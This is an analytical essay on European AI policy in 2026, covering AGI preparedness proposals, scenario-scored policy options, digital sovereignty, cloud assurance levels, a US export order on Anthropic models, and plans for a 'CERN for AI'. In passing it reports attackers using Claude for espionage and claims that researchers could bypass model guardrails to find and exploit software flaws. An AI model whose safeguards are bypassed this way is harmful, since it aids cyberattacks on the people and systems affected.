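Some of these numbers are uncertain. The computing figure comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers. For venture funding, CFG's April 2026 report on policy options puts the EU's share in early 2024 at 12 per cent, twice the share listed. One survey found almost no gap in businesses' use of AI, with 80 per cent of European respondents and 82 per cent of North American ones reporting some use. But Europe would still be far behind the United States even if its true shares of computing and funding were double those in the list.

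Europe has some bargaining power. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the EU has about 440 million consumers. But ASML depends on American technology, the Dutch government largely controls its export licences, and the United States could retaliate by restricting chips, cloud services or military support.

The authors find Europe's strategies increasingly ambitious but fragmented across several Commission departments and 27 governments. InvestAI, a Commission initiative, aims to mobilise €200 billion, but only about €7 billion of that was new public money. The rest depended largely on private investors, so the €200 billion total is a poor measure of what the EU had decided to spend.

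### Why ask for another report?

Negele and colleagues make a single recommendation. They want the Commission President to commission an AGI Preparedness Report that answers three questions:

- How can Europe benefit economically from AGI while remaining sovereign?
- How can its institutions and societies prepare for rapid change?
- How can it strengthen international stability, security and shared prosperity?

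The proposed AGI report is modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. Draghi had a mandate from the Commission President, a team of 11 Commission experts, and enough standing to recommend things that governments disliked. Under the proposal, a similarly prominent person with technical credibility would lead the AGI report, which would take about six months and end with a presentation to the European Council.

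Negele and colleagues want to go further than Draghi in some respects. Their team would include specialists who work at frontier AI companies, at salaries possibly several times the normal EU scale. The team would not follow the usual practice of spreading posts across member states. The report would also have to set out which tasks belong to Brussels and which to national governments.

They give three reasons for asking for a report before measures. First, mistakes could be very expensive, since hundreds of billions of euros in data centres could go to waste if the technology changed. Second, AGI would affect so many policy areas that separate departments might work against each other. Third, technical details can change which policy makes sense. For example, rules that focus on training compute become less useful if developers get better results by letting models "think" for longer, and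 not only by training larger ones.

The obvious objection to a six-month study is that Europe already has plenty of reports. A year after Draghi's appeared, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of his 383 recommendations, or 11.2 per cent. The paper argues that his report still changed how European institutions discuss and measure competitiveness. This is a reasonable defence of the study, but changing how institutions discuss a cyberattack will not protect anyone from one. The study would be most useful if governments agreed beforehand to take decisions on its findings by a fixed date.

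Less than four months later, CFG proposed twenty measures in its April report without waiting for such a report. Its lead author, Janků, had also co-written the RAND Europe report. The two positions are compatible if the twenty measures make sense whatever the larger plan turns out to be, which CFG tried to show.

### Twenty options for five futures

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* starts from five scenarios for how AI might develop:

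- **Plateau:** AI improves steadily but with diminishing returns, and Europe narrows the gap with the leaders.
- **Big AI:** progress continues at its current pace, and a few companies come to dominate.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete over AI and pay less attention to safety.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious incident, or strong evidence of danger, leads governments to negotiate common rules and perhaps a pause.
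- **Takeoff:** AI systems fully automate AI research and improve very quickly.

CFG drew up a list of more than forty policies, and seven of its staff members scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty of implementation. They also judged how the policies would perform in each scenario and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept the twenty that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those the evaluators were confident about and voted for.

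| Option | Urgency | Tractability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify EU capital markets | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Hire AI experts into government | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Create special zones for data centres | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Set up agile research agencies | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Simplify rules for using AI across borders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Prepare tax systems for automation | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Use AI to defend critical infrastructure | 3 | 3 | 2 |
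| Make AI models harder to misuse | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Build high-security data centres | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Strengthen leverage in semiconductors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fund tools for public deliberation and AI skills | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Depend less on others for energy, materials and security | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Make European industry essential to AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fund basic AI safety science | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Clarify digital regulation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
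| Promote the Code of Practice abroad | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Create a CERN for AI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Develop ways to verify AI agreements | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Run joint scientific AI programmes | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperate with countries such as the UK and Japan | 2 | not given | not given |

The tax option shows how the method works. European governments depend heavily on taxing labour. Suppose a call centre worker costs an employer €50,000 a year, of which €20,000 goes to the state in income tax and social contributions. The employer replaces the worker with a €10,000 voice service from an American company and makes €40,000 more profit. At a corporate tax rate of 20 per cent, the state collects €8,000 of that profit, which is €12,000 less than it received before, and it may also have to pay unemployment benefit. Centre for Future Generations staff recommend that finance ministries plan for such losses while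 labour markets are still stable.

In the Plateau scenario, few workers lose their jobs and tax revenue stays fairly stable, so CFG considers planning less urgent. In Big AI, AI replaces many more workers and a few foreign companies may collect much of the income, so CFG considers planning important. It reaches the same conclusion for Arms Race because significant job losses begin there too. In Diplomacy, a plan would help governments manage a transition they had agreed to coordinate. In Takeoff, income from labour could collapse quickly, so CFG rates planning as critical.

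The option looks robust largely because it only involves making a plan. A finance ministry would lose little by modelling several tax reforms it never used, but raising corporate taxes immediately could drive companies away in Plateau and gain nothing in return. CFG warns about this, and adds that taxes on AI could slow adoption and that rules to protect jobs could make European companies less competitive. The scores therefore support studying the problem, but not any particular tax change.

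This kind of exercise is still useful because it makes people ask whether a policy would help if their preferred forecast turned out to be wrong, and it shows which policies depend on a particular future. For instance, making European industry essential to AI matters less in the Takeoff scenario because rapid automation might bypass existing industrial partnerships.

The scores cannot show that these are the twenty best policies. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote the scenarios, drew up the list and supplied all seven evaluators, and it acknowledges that the results rest on subjective judgement. It gave the scenarios no probabilities, so a policy that helps a lot in an unlikely future can look as good as one that helps in a likely future. CFG warns that a policy can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another, yet in its twenty final verdicts it never names a scenario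 in which the policy would do harm.

The ratings are also quite loose. All twenty options score either 2 or 3 for urgency. The six options listed as "very urgent" in the report's conclusion also differ from those in the scorecards. The conclusion leaves out hiring experts and making models harder to misuse, and includes digital regulation and semiconductors instead.

A more serious problem is that CFG scored the options individually but tells governments to adopt them as a package, warning that partial implementation may not bring even partial results. It acknowledges in an annex that its method does not capture how the options depend on one another. If the warning is right, a high score for one policy is weak evidence of how it would work without the others. Some options clearly could work alone, though, such as better cyber defence, which would be useful to a hospital whether or not the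 EU ever built a CERN for AI.

### If AGI comes late

Much of the Centre for Future Generations' (CFG) list would be worthwhile even if AGI did not arrive until 2060, because it deals with problems that already exist. The case for stronger cyber defence does not depend on AGI, since Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that attackers had used Claude in a large espionage campaign. The case for unified capital markets does not depend on it either, since Draghi made it on general economic grounds. CFG's *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* goes further and claims that existing systems could fundamentally change society without new breakthroughs.

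That claim is plausible, but the scenarios do not prove it. Even in Plateau, the most modest of the five, AI keeps improving and spreads widely. CFG would probably have found less change if it had included a future in which most companies tried AI and gave up on it. If a policy is worthwhile even without AGI, the prospect of AGI makes it more urgent but is not really the reason to adopt it.

For policies that do depend on AGI, the chance of AGI needed to justify them depends on their cost relative to the losses they would prevent. Suppose a €10 million study would prevent €10 billion of wasted spending if AGI arrived by 2030, and would otherwise be useless. It would be worth paying for if the chance of AGI by then were above 0.1 per cent, and every forecast in the first table is well above that. A €100 billion building programme that would prevent €400 billion of losses under the same condition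 would need a chance above 25 per cent. The chance is about 25 per cent in Epoch AI's pooled judgements, but 8 per cent in its pooled models. The same evidence can therefore justify the study without justifying the building programme.

Negele and colleagues argue that capacity built for an early arrival of AGI would keep its value if progress slowed, while preparing only for a late one would leave Europe dangerously exposed. Experienced staff, tested emergency procedures and better laws can indeed remain useful for decades if someone keeps them up to date, but AI chips and reports age much faster. The Centre for Future Generations describes how the Dutch government's scientific council spent three and a half years on a 500-page study of AI that came out before ChatGPT and did not mention large language models. An AGI Preparedness Report from 2026 could look just as dated by 2036, so it would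 need regular revision.

Governments could also prepare expensive measures now and decide in advance what would prompt them to go ahead. Negele and colleagues suggest triggers for faster decisions, including widespread disruption of the labour market, a credible demonstration that AI could enable a catastrophe, and models that work independently on month-long tasks. The last trigger would be hard to use at present because METR's tests are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

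## What does digital sovereignty mean for frontier AI?

Negele and colleagues want the Commission President's report to explain how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign. That is hard to do without a definition of "sovereign", and the Commission has not settled on one. Its main proposal on the subject uses the words "sovereign" and "sovereignty" 72 times in 129 pages without defining them, according to Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*.

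Some people who use the term "digital sovereignty" want Europeans to own the technology. Others want legal control, so that no foreign law can reach the data or stop the service. Several of the think tanks care more about having enough bargaining power to deter other countries from cutting Europe off. Some people mainly want assured access to the best models, whoever makes them.

### The case for each meaning

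The case for European ownership is that a company's owners receive its profits and decide what it builds, whom it serves and where it reinvests. EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, while three companies from outside the EU hold over 70 per cent, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). If AI comes to do much of the economy's work, a similar split in the AI market would send a lot of Europe's income abroad and leave few Europeans who know how to build the systems. But owning one layer of the technology does not remove dependence on the others. For example, a European developer that trains its models on American chips will need more of them for its next model.

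Supporters of legal control ask which governments can order a provider to hand over data or switch off a service. The owner's nationality matters to them mainly because it helps answer that question. The European Commission worries that foreign laws applying outside their own territory could enable espionage, sabotage or political pressure through the threat of an embargo. Legal control has the advantage that auditors can check much of it by examining contracts, company structures and software, but a service with perfect legal protection may still be worse than the foreign one it replaces.

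Judith Dada, a partner at the venture capital firm Visionaries Club, and seven co-authors argue for bargaining power in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*. Six of the co-authors also worked on Europe 2031. The group points out that many countries control some part of the AI supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, Japan makes much of the equipment for chip factories, and Canada, France and Norway have plenty of energy. A coalition of such middle powers could negotiate with Washington from a stronger position than any of them alone.

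The group also argues that rigid employment rules slow the adoption of new technology and so shrink the market that gives the EU its leverage. It recommends the Danish model, which makes dismissal easier but funds retraining and generous income support.

Bargaining power could also affect whether Europe can enforce its rules. The AI Act assumes that American providers want to keep European customers, as Daan Juijn of Arq argued in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026). If compute became very scarce, these providers could sell all their capacity elsewhere and would have less reason to comply. But Dada and her co-authors acknowledge that bargaining power is fragile, because technical progress can make a particular component unnecessary. It also achieves nothing unless someone uses it in negotiations, which may provoke retaliation.

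Assured access is the meaning closest to most users' interests. A doctor, a small manufacturer or a team defending a power grid gains little from knowing that a weaker model is European. Dada and her co-authors support European attempts to build frontier models, but they note that these will take years and may fail. Europe would need access to foreign models in the meantime, and permanently if they failed. This access is difficult to assure because a supplier can keep its promise only as long as its own government allows it. There may also be good safety reasons to restrict a dangerous model, so an unconditional right to every new system would be unwise.

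These aims can support one another. For example, Dada's group wants bargaining power largely to get assured access. The aims conflict when money is limited or when the best available service is foreign.

### One hospital, four arrangements

Suppose a public hospital in Frankfurt uses an American model to summarise patients' records and suggest diagnoses. The model runs in a local data centre owned by an American cloud company, so the records never leave Germany and the hospital satisfies any rule about where it must keep its data. American authorities could still compel the cloud company to disclose the records, because the US CLOUD Act covers data that American-controlled providers hold anywhere in the world. The US government could also restrict the model itself, so the hospital has no guarantee that it can keep using the best model available today.

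If the developer instead let a European-owned cloud company run the model and received no patient data itself, American authorities would find it much harder to obtain the records, but they could still order the developer to withdraw the model. The hospital would escape most of that risk if it also switched to a European model, but it would probably be using a weaker one, since the best European models still trailed the American leaders in late 2025. This might not matter for routine summaries, but it could for a rare disease.

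The hospital could also stay with the American cloud while European governments negotiated a guarantee that the service would continue.

| Arrangement | European ownership | Beyond the reach of foreign law | Access to the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model on an American cloud in Frankfurt | No | No | Yes, but not guaranteed |
| American model on a European cloud | Cloud only | Data mostly, service no | Yes, but not guaranteed |
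| European model on a European cloud | Yes | Mostly | Not while European models are behind |
| American model on an American cloud, with an agreement between governments | No | No | Yes, if Washington keeps the agreement |

The table leaves out bargaining power because a hospital has almost none. The EU and its member states have that power, and it would largely determine whether the agreement in the last row held.

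### The Commission's plan for data centres

The Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package, published on 3 June 2026, consists of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, a second Chips Act, an open-source strategy, and a roadmap for digitalisation and AI in the energy sector (Open Future, *European Technological Sovereignty Package*, 2026). The Cloud and AI Development Act matters most for frontier AI because it covers both the supply of computing and the conditions under which public bodies may buy it.

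With this proposal, the European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and meet the EU's needs by 2035. To triple in that time, capacity would have to grow by about 17 to 25 per cent a year, and the EU's share of world capacity would rise only if capacity elsewhere grew more slowly.

Member states adding data centres would have to designate "acceleration zones". Each zone would give developers a single contact point and a general permit covering most of the usual approvals. The permit would not cover connection to the electricity grid, which is a serious omission if electricity is the main bottleneck. The Commission could also designate especially valuable data centres as strategic projects, which would help them get public support.

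The Commission estimates that the expansion will cost €200 billion by 2036 and expects private investors to provide most of the money. Juijn welcomed the faster permits but told Science|Business that the plan was "too little, too late", because American hyperscalers were spending as much on AI data centres in a single quarter of 2026 as Europe planned to spend over ten years.

American companies could build many of the new data centres in Europe, so more data centres would not necessarily mean more European ownership. Dada's group accepts this and wants Europe to raise its share of global AI compute from 5 to 20 per cent within five years, partly by inviting American firms to build data centres there in return for access to their models. For someone who wants European ownership, this programme could make the problem worse.

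### The four sovereignty levels

The proposal's main tool for sovereignty is a scale of four "Union assurance levels" for the cloud services that public bodies buy. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria. Estimates of how much public-sector work would fall into each level come from the Commission's working assumptions, as reported in the Irish law firm William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* (2026). The figure for level 3 is what remains after subtracting the other estimates from the total.

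| Level | Main conditions | Who assesses the service | Expected share of public-sector workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has a legal base in the EU and normally keeps infrastructure and customer data there | The provider itself | About 70% |
| 2 | Staff and technical support are also in the EU; safeguards prevent foreign access, disruption and sanctions | An independent auditor | About 20% |
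| 3 | No foreign control, except from countries the Commission has recognised; staff are EU citizens | An independent auditor | About 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control at all, including over the development of the software | An independent auditor | About 1% |

National authorities would then recognise qualifying services, and this recognition would apply throughout the EU. From level 2 upwards, providers would also have to prevent foreign companies from training AI systems on data from the service.

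Each government would have a year after the law took effect to decide which public activities matter for public order, in sectors such as health, energy, transport, defence and policing, and to assign each one a level from 2 to 4. Other public bodies would need at least level 1. If the Frankfurt hospital's cloud service fell short of the assigned level, the hospital would have up to 12 months to move to one that met it. Private companies in critical sectors could make similar assessments, but would not have to unless the Commission adopted further rules.

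Public buyers could depart from the requirements in exceptional cases, for example if no recognised service could meet their needs or if the cost would be disproportionate. These exceptions could become an important loophole for frontier AI. A hospital might argue, perhaps correctly, that no recognised service was comparable to the latest American model.

American cloud companies could reach level 1 fairly easily and level 2 with more effort, but they would have to restructure to reach level 3 or 4. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, acknowledged that the highest levels would be very difficult for American firms to reach while the CLOUD Act remained in force. William Fry sees joint ventures like Google's partnership with S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, as the realistic route to level 3.

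The Commission could in theory recognise the United States as a trusted country for level 3, but only if the country had no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States would struggle to meet either condition after what it did in June 2026.

### What the levels miss

Cloud companies already sell "sovereign" versions of their services to worried European customers. The European Commission writes in the introduction to its proposal that these versions "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because foreign laws can still apply to the provider and someone could still degrade or disrupt the service. The passage names no companies, but Science|Business applies it to the American offers, which is the natural reading because American companies dominate the market.

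This criticism is hard to reconcile with level 2, which a provider under American control could reach by proving that it had prevented foreign access to customer data. If American law can compel the provider to hand over the data, it is unclear what would count as proof. Encryption can help protect stored records if only the hospital holds the key. But an AI model normally has to read a record unencrypted to summarise it, so encryption protects AI services less well than storage.

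An even bigger gap is that the Commission's definition of a cloud service includes remote access to an AI system but explicitly excludes the system itself and its underlying model. The Frankfurt hospital could therefore use a cloud service with the highest rating and still depend on a model that a foreign government could withdraw. The criteria for the levels also exclude hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on American chips.

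The four levels measure the sovereignty of the cloud service much more than that of the AI that runs on it. The Commission deals with frontier models separately, by offering public computing time to a few European "priority projects".

The proposal also favours European technology in public purchasing. When public bodies buy innovative cloud or AI products, they would have to consider how much a bidder contributes to the European industry. According to William Fry, this criterion would be worth at most 15 of 120 points, so it would rarely decide a competition unless the bids were close.

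### Where the proposal stands

The Council received the Commission's proposal on 3 June 2026. The text was still a proposal on 3 August, when the law firm Simmons & Simmons published its *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). William Fry considered adoption unlikely before 2027 and warned that the conditions for the levels could change during negotiations.

National governments had asked for something like this in December 2025, when the Council called for common criteria for sovereign cloud services, partly to deal with foreign laws that apply within the EU. But governments' interests differ. Ireland, for example, hosts the European operations of the largest American technology companies, which provide a substantial part of its corporate tax revenue, and strict ownership rules would make it less attractive to them.

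The proposed timeline is also slow compared with the pace of AI development. Even if the law took effect in early 2027, governments could take until 2028 to finish their assessments, and the Frankfurt hospital might not have to move its records until 2029.

### The Mythos and Fable episode

Europe had a practical test of its dependence while the Commission was preparing and presenting the package. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about forty companies, saying it wanted to assess the cybersecurity risks. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported that the Commission then began negotiating for permission to test the model.

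In early June Anthropic authorised ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to use the model. ENISA had not tested it by 7 July because the Commission and Anthropic were still negotiating the conditions for the evaluation. OpenAI had created fewer obstacles to testing its model, GPT-5.5. The delay therefore came at least partly from Anthropic's terms and the EU's response to them, not only from American policy.

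On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5, to the public. In a letter three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it would need a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safety guardrails. A user who bypassed them could find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the reported weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

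CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) pointed out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. European customers lost access overnight, nine days after the Commission had presented its package.

The Commerce Department used what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It had often sent such letters about chips going to China. Just Security, writing before the legal grounds were known, expected this one to rest on powers over weapons of mass destruction. Mayer Brown later identified two other grounds:

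- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had also advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere, including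 those in allied states. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said this allowed it to supply the model to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the controls on both models after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

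The US government can also influence access without formal orders. Also on 26 June, another American developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners. It described this as a short-term step before wider release. On 7 July the Commission complained that companies often restrict their most advanced models without transparent criteria, although it accepted that security could justify restrictions. It announced work on common conditions for access as part of a plan for cybersecurity and AI.

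### What the episode says about sovereignty

The June order strongly supports part of the case for legal control. A foreign government used its own law to interrupt a service for European customers, who had no say. But the order concerned the supply of models, not access to data, so it provides no new evidence about whether American authorities read European records. The proposed assurance levels would not have prevented the interruption either, because Anthropic would still have needed a licence to supply Fable 5 even if the Frankfurt hospital had used it through a level 4 cloud service.

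The case for assured access also looks stronger, though the episode shows how hard such access is to guarantee. A better contract with Anthropic would not have been enough, because the company could not override the Commerce Department. An agreement between governments might have helped, especially if it required notice and consultation before any restriction. ENISA's experience suggests that permission to use a model is of little value until both sides agree how to test it. This more ordinary problem would remain even if the United States never imposed another export control.

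Dada and her co-authors see the order as a warning that Europe needs more bargaining power. The episode is consistent with that view but does not test it. Washington lifted the controls after less than three weeks, and it is unclear whether European pressure contributed. American customers had also lost access to the models, so the government had domestic reasons to change course. Testing the view would require a restriction that hurt only foreigners, followed by a European threat to withhold something the United States needed.

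How strongly the order supports the case for European ownership depends on how much people come to rely on a few models. A European developer would not have needed Lutnick's permission to keep its own model running. But the order covered only two models, one of which had been public for three days, and users could switch to older or competing ones. A hospital with a second supplier would probably have managed. The order alone is therefore weak evidence for spending tens of billions of euros on a European replacement. The same order would do far more harm if hospitals, banks and ministries had built their daily work around one model that nothing else could match.

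## Should Europe build its own frontier AI?

Some people want Europe to build its own model, partly because the US order of June 2026 could not have stopped a European company from running one it had built itself. Since 2024 CFG has proposed that governments do this through a public laboratory, a "CERN for AI". The Commission has so far created something much smaller. Daan Juijn, who helped write CFG's proposal, now thinks Europe should assume it has lost the contest in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

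### Where the idea came from

In her political guidelines of 18 July 2024, von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published its report later, on 4 September. CFG's *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024) presented the report as a detailed plan for making her proposal succeed.

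Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University, had championed the idea before either of them, and the Commission's scientific advisers backed a version of it earlier in 2024. A Commission source told Science|Business at the time that member states would struggle to agree on one location for such a sensitive technology. CFG mainly added a much larger budget and a focus on general-purpose AI.

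### The laboratory CFG wants

*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, argued that no single European government or company could afford to compete in large general-purpose models. It proposed a laboratory with a budget of €30 to €35 billion over three years. Reddel and Pataki estimated that the laboratory would need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, at no more than five sites, to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

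*Building CERN for AI*, a January 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and useful applications for it. Researchers there would try to understand what happens inside a model, put mathematical limits on its behaviour and make it invent fewer answers. At least a quarter of the computing and staff budget would go to this basic science, because CFG feared that managers would otherwise prefer quick applications. The rest would go to training large models, applying them to problems such as cyber defence, and designing hardware.

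CFG would divide the research between funded missions and a central laboratory. The missions would follow the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency. A programme director would get a budget, five to seven years, and the freedom to fund universities and companies across Europe. The central laboratory would employ its own teams for work that is sensitive or needs the same people to collaborate closely for years.

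For example, a director who wanted a model that predicts how battery materials behave could fund groups in Delft, Lyon and Kraków. A team teaching a model to find flaws in software would work inside the secure central site, because the same skill could help an attacker. The directors of both projects would first spend three months defending their plans before the laboratory's leaders and independent experts. Splitting the work this way also helps politically, because only one country can host the central site but many can receive mission money.

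A board of political representatives from the member countries would set the strategy, and the laboratory's leaders would manage its daily work. Two independent expert boards would advise on whether the work still served the mission and whether to scale up or release a model. Companies could advise and contribute money but would not govern. The founding members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, plus partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

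CFG chose politicians for the board because it thought governments would otherwise exert influence behind the scenes. It also recognised that these politicians might favour projects that helped their own countries' industries, so it wanted to keep them out of decisions about individual programmes. That restriction would be hard to enforce against the governments that paid for the laboratory.

The legal form would be a Joint Undertaking, a research partnership that the EU can create under Article 187 of its treaty. EuroHPC, which buys and runs European supercomputers, is already one. A Joint Undertaking could offer more competitive salaries than a Commission department, and the Council could create it without every national parliament having to ratify a new treaty.

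Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead the research confederation CAIRNE, want a treaty to create a publicly governed AI centre with the independence and stability of the original CERN. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* summarises their viewpoint. The drawback is that a treaty could take years. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, but CERN's founding convention did not take effect until September 1954, about four years and nine months later. At that pace, an AI laboratory proposed in January 2027 would not legally exist until autumn 2031.

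### What the Commission created instead

In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that coordinates computing, data, researchers and grants that remain spread across Europe. StartupCafe's *UE lansează RAISE, un „institut virtual” de inteligență artificială* put the pilot's budget at €107 million, including €75 million for research and doctoral networks. The money comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which is also due to contribute €600 million for computing time at future AI gigafactories. The Commission hopes to expand RAISE under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

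| | CERN for AI, as proposed | RAISE, as created |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Joint Undertaking with a central laboratory | Virtual institute |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | €107 million for the pilot, plus €600 million for computing time |
| Own research teams | Yes | No |
| Main purpose | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | AI for scientific research, with some basic research on AI |
| Computing | Its own sites, with about 200,000 superchips | Time at shared AI factories and gigafactories |

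Even with the funding for computing, RAISE has about 2 per cent of the budget CFG wanted. It is part of a larger plan to double Horizon Europe's AI spending to more than €3 billion a year, according to the European Pharmaceutical Review's *Europe unveils science strategy as it looks to become an ‘AI continent’*. That money would support many separate projects, so it is not comparable to a single laboratory's budget.

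In October 2026 the Commission invited companies and foundations to add to RAISE's resources. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* listed the first contributors as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers, Mistral and Google DeepMind. Contributors may offer money, models, computing, data, software or training, and must show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests.

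The pledges with published values are small:

- Google offered up to 200 researchers access to specialised AI models and $3 million in cloud credits, according to BOL News' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud offer $3 million in AI resources*. That is an average of $15,000 each if all 200 places are filled.
- The scientific publisher Frontiers promised to prepare 1,000 research datasets for AI and award 100 publication grants. In *Frontiers pledges €1.6 million worth of support to make Horizon Europe research* (2026), it valued these services itself.
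- Elsevier, another publisher, offered 4,000 software licences and about €1 million a year for research and training, according to *Elsevier Commits to Accelerate AI-Driven Science Across Europe* (2026). Three quarters of the licences are for clinical, nursing and anatomy products.

These contributions could help a biologist who cannot afford computing time, but do little to give Europe control over frontier AI. Some even introduce researchers to American services they may later have to pay for.

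### CFG's objection to RAISE

When the Commission published its plan for RAISE in October 2025, CFG praised its diagnosis but complained that it was "trying to do too many things at once". The Centre for Future Generations' *the RAISE trilemma* asked the Commission to choose between three designs:

- **Support for academics:** RAISE would give university researchers more computing. CFG thought this worthwhile, but warned that foreign companies might profit from the results because Europe has few AI companies of its own.
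- **A DARPA-style agency:** RAISE would fund risky projects and help turn them into products. CFG thought a network that probably needed the agreement of at least 14 member states for key decisions would be too slow for this.
- **A frontier laboratory:** RAISE would employ its own researchers and train large models. This would cost far more, and CFG acknowledged that the EU might struggle to find the money soon enough.

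The objection partly conflicts with the Centre for Future Generations' (CFG) own advice. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, submitted before the plan came out, CFG had asked for a central hub with its own researchers as well as missions across Europe. It wanted this one institution to develop general-purpose models, advance AI safety, design hardware, and apply AI to medicine, climate science and robotics. CFG was therefore willing to combine several tasks if the institution had enough money and independence. Its criticism makes more sense as a warning about what €107 million can achieve.

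Hoos and Irgens criticised the Commission more sharply in *The European Commission is playing with words*, published in Science|Business. They emphasised that CERN brings people, money and equipment together in one place. Researchers later return home with what they have learned. A virtual institute can share equipment, but it is much less likely to create a team that works together every day.

### The gigafactories

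AI gigafactories are very large data centres that the EU plans to build with governments and companies. They would be bigger than the existing "AI factories", a network of 19 public computing sites that mainly serve start-ups and researchers. In February 2025 the Commission set aside €20 billion of InvestAI's funding target for the gigafactories, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*. In October 2025 the Commission was working towards at least four gigafactories.

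CFG's blueprint estimated that €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 GB200 superchips. At that price, €20 billion would buy about 250,000 if none of it went on buildings or power. That is slightly more than CFG wanted for one laboratory, but several sites and many users would share them. CFG expected governments and businesses to allocate at least 83 per cent of the computing time, which would leave at most the equivalent of 42,500 superchips for EU programmes, including RAISE.

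Agenda Digitale (2026) reported that potential investors from 16 member states had expressed interest worth more than €230 billion, but these expressions of interest are not binding. Progress has also been slow. The Commission still described the gigafactories as "upcoming" in early 2026, a year after it announced the funding. Any delay affects RAISE directly, because it cannot use its €600 million of computing time until the sites open. CFG suggested that it start in the smaller AI factories and rent cloud services in the meantime. Europe's high electricity prices would also make the same chips more expensive to run than in the United States.

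### The Expert Forum

In November 2025, the Commission launched a separate programme for the most capable models, the European Frontier AI Initiative, in Berlin. The AI Office set up an Expert Forum on Frontier AI to advise on it. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* (2026) invited European developers, investors, industrial companies and other experts to apply by 12 March 2026 and to send written recommendations.

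The Forum first met online on 23 April, for four and a half hours. It used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. More than 100 experts took part. According to Agenda Digitale, the members included:

- nine European AI developers, among them Mistral and the German image-model company Black Forest Labs
- about 50 technical researchers
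- about 40 people from companies and investors, including large non-European developers
- about 20 people from think tanks and universities

Officials from the Commission and member states also attended. If all the experts had spoken, each would have had less than three minutes, so much of the detail probably came from the written statements.

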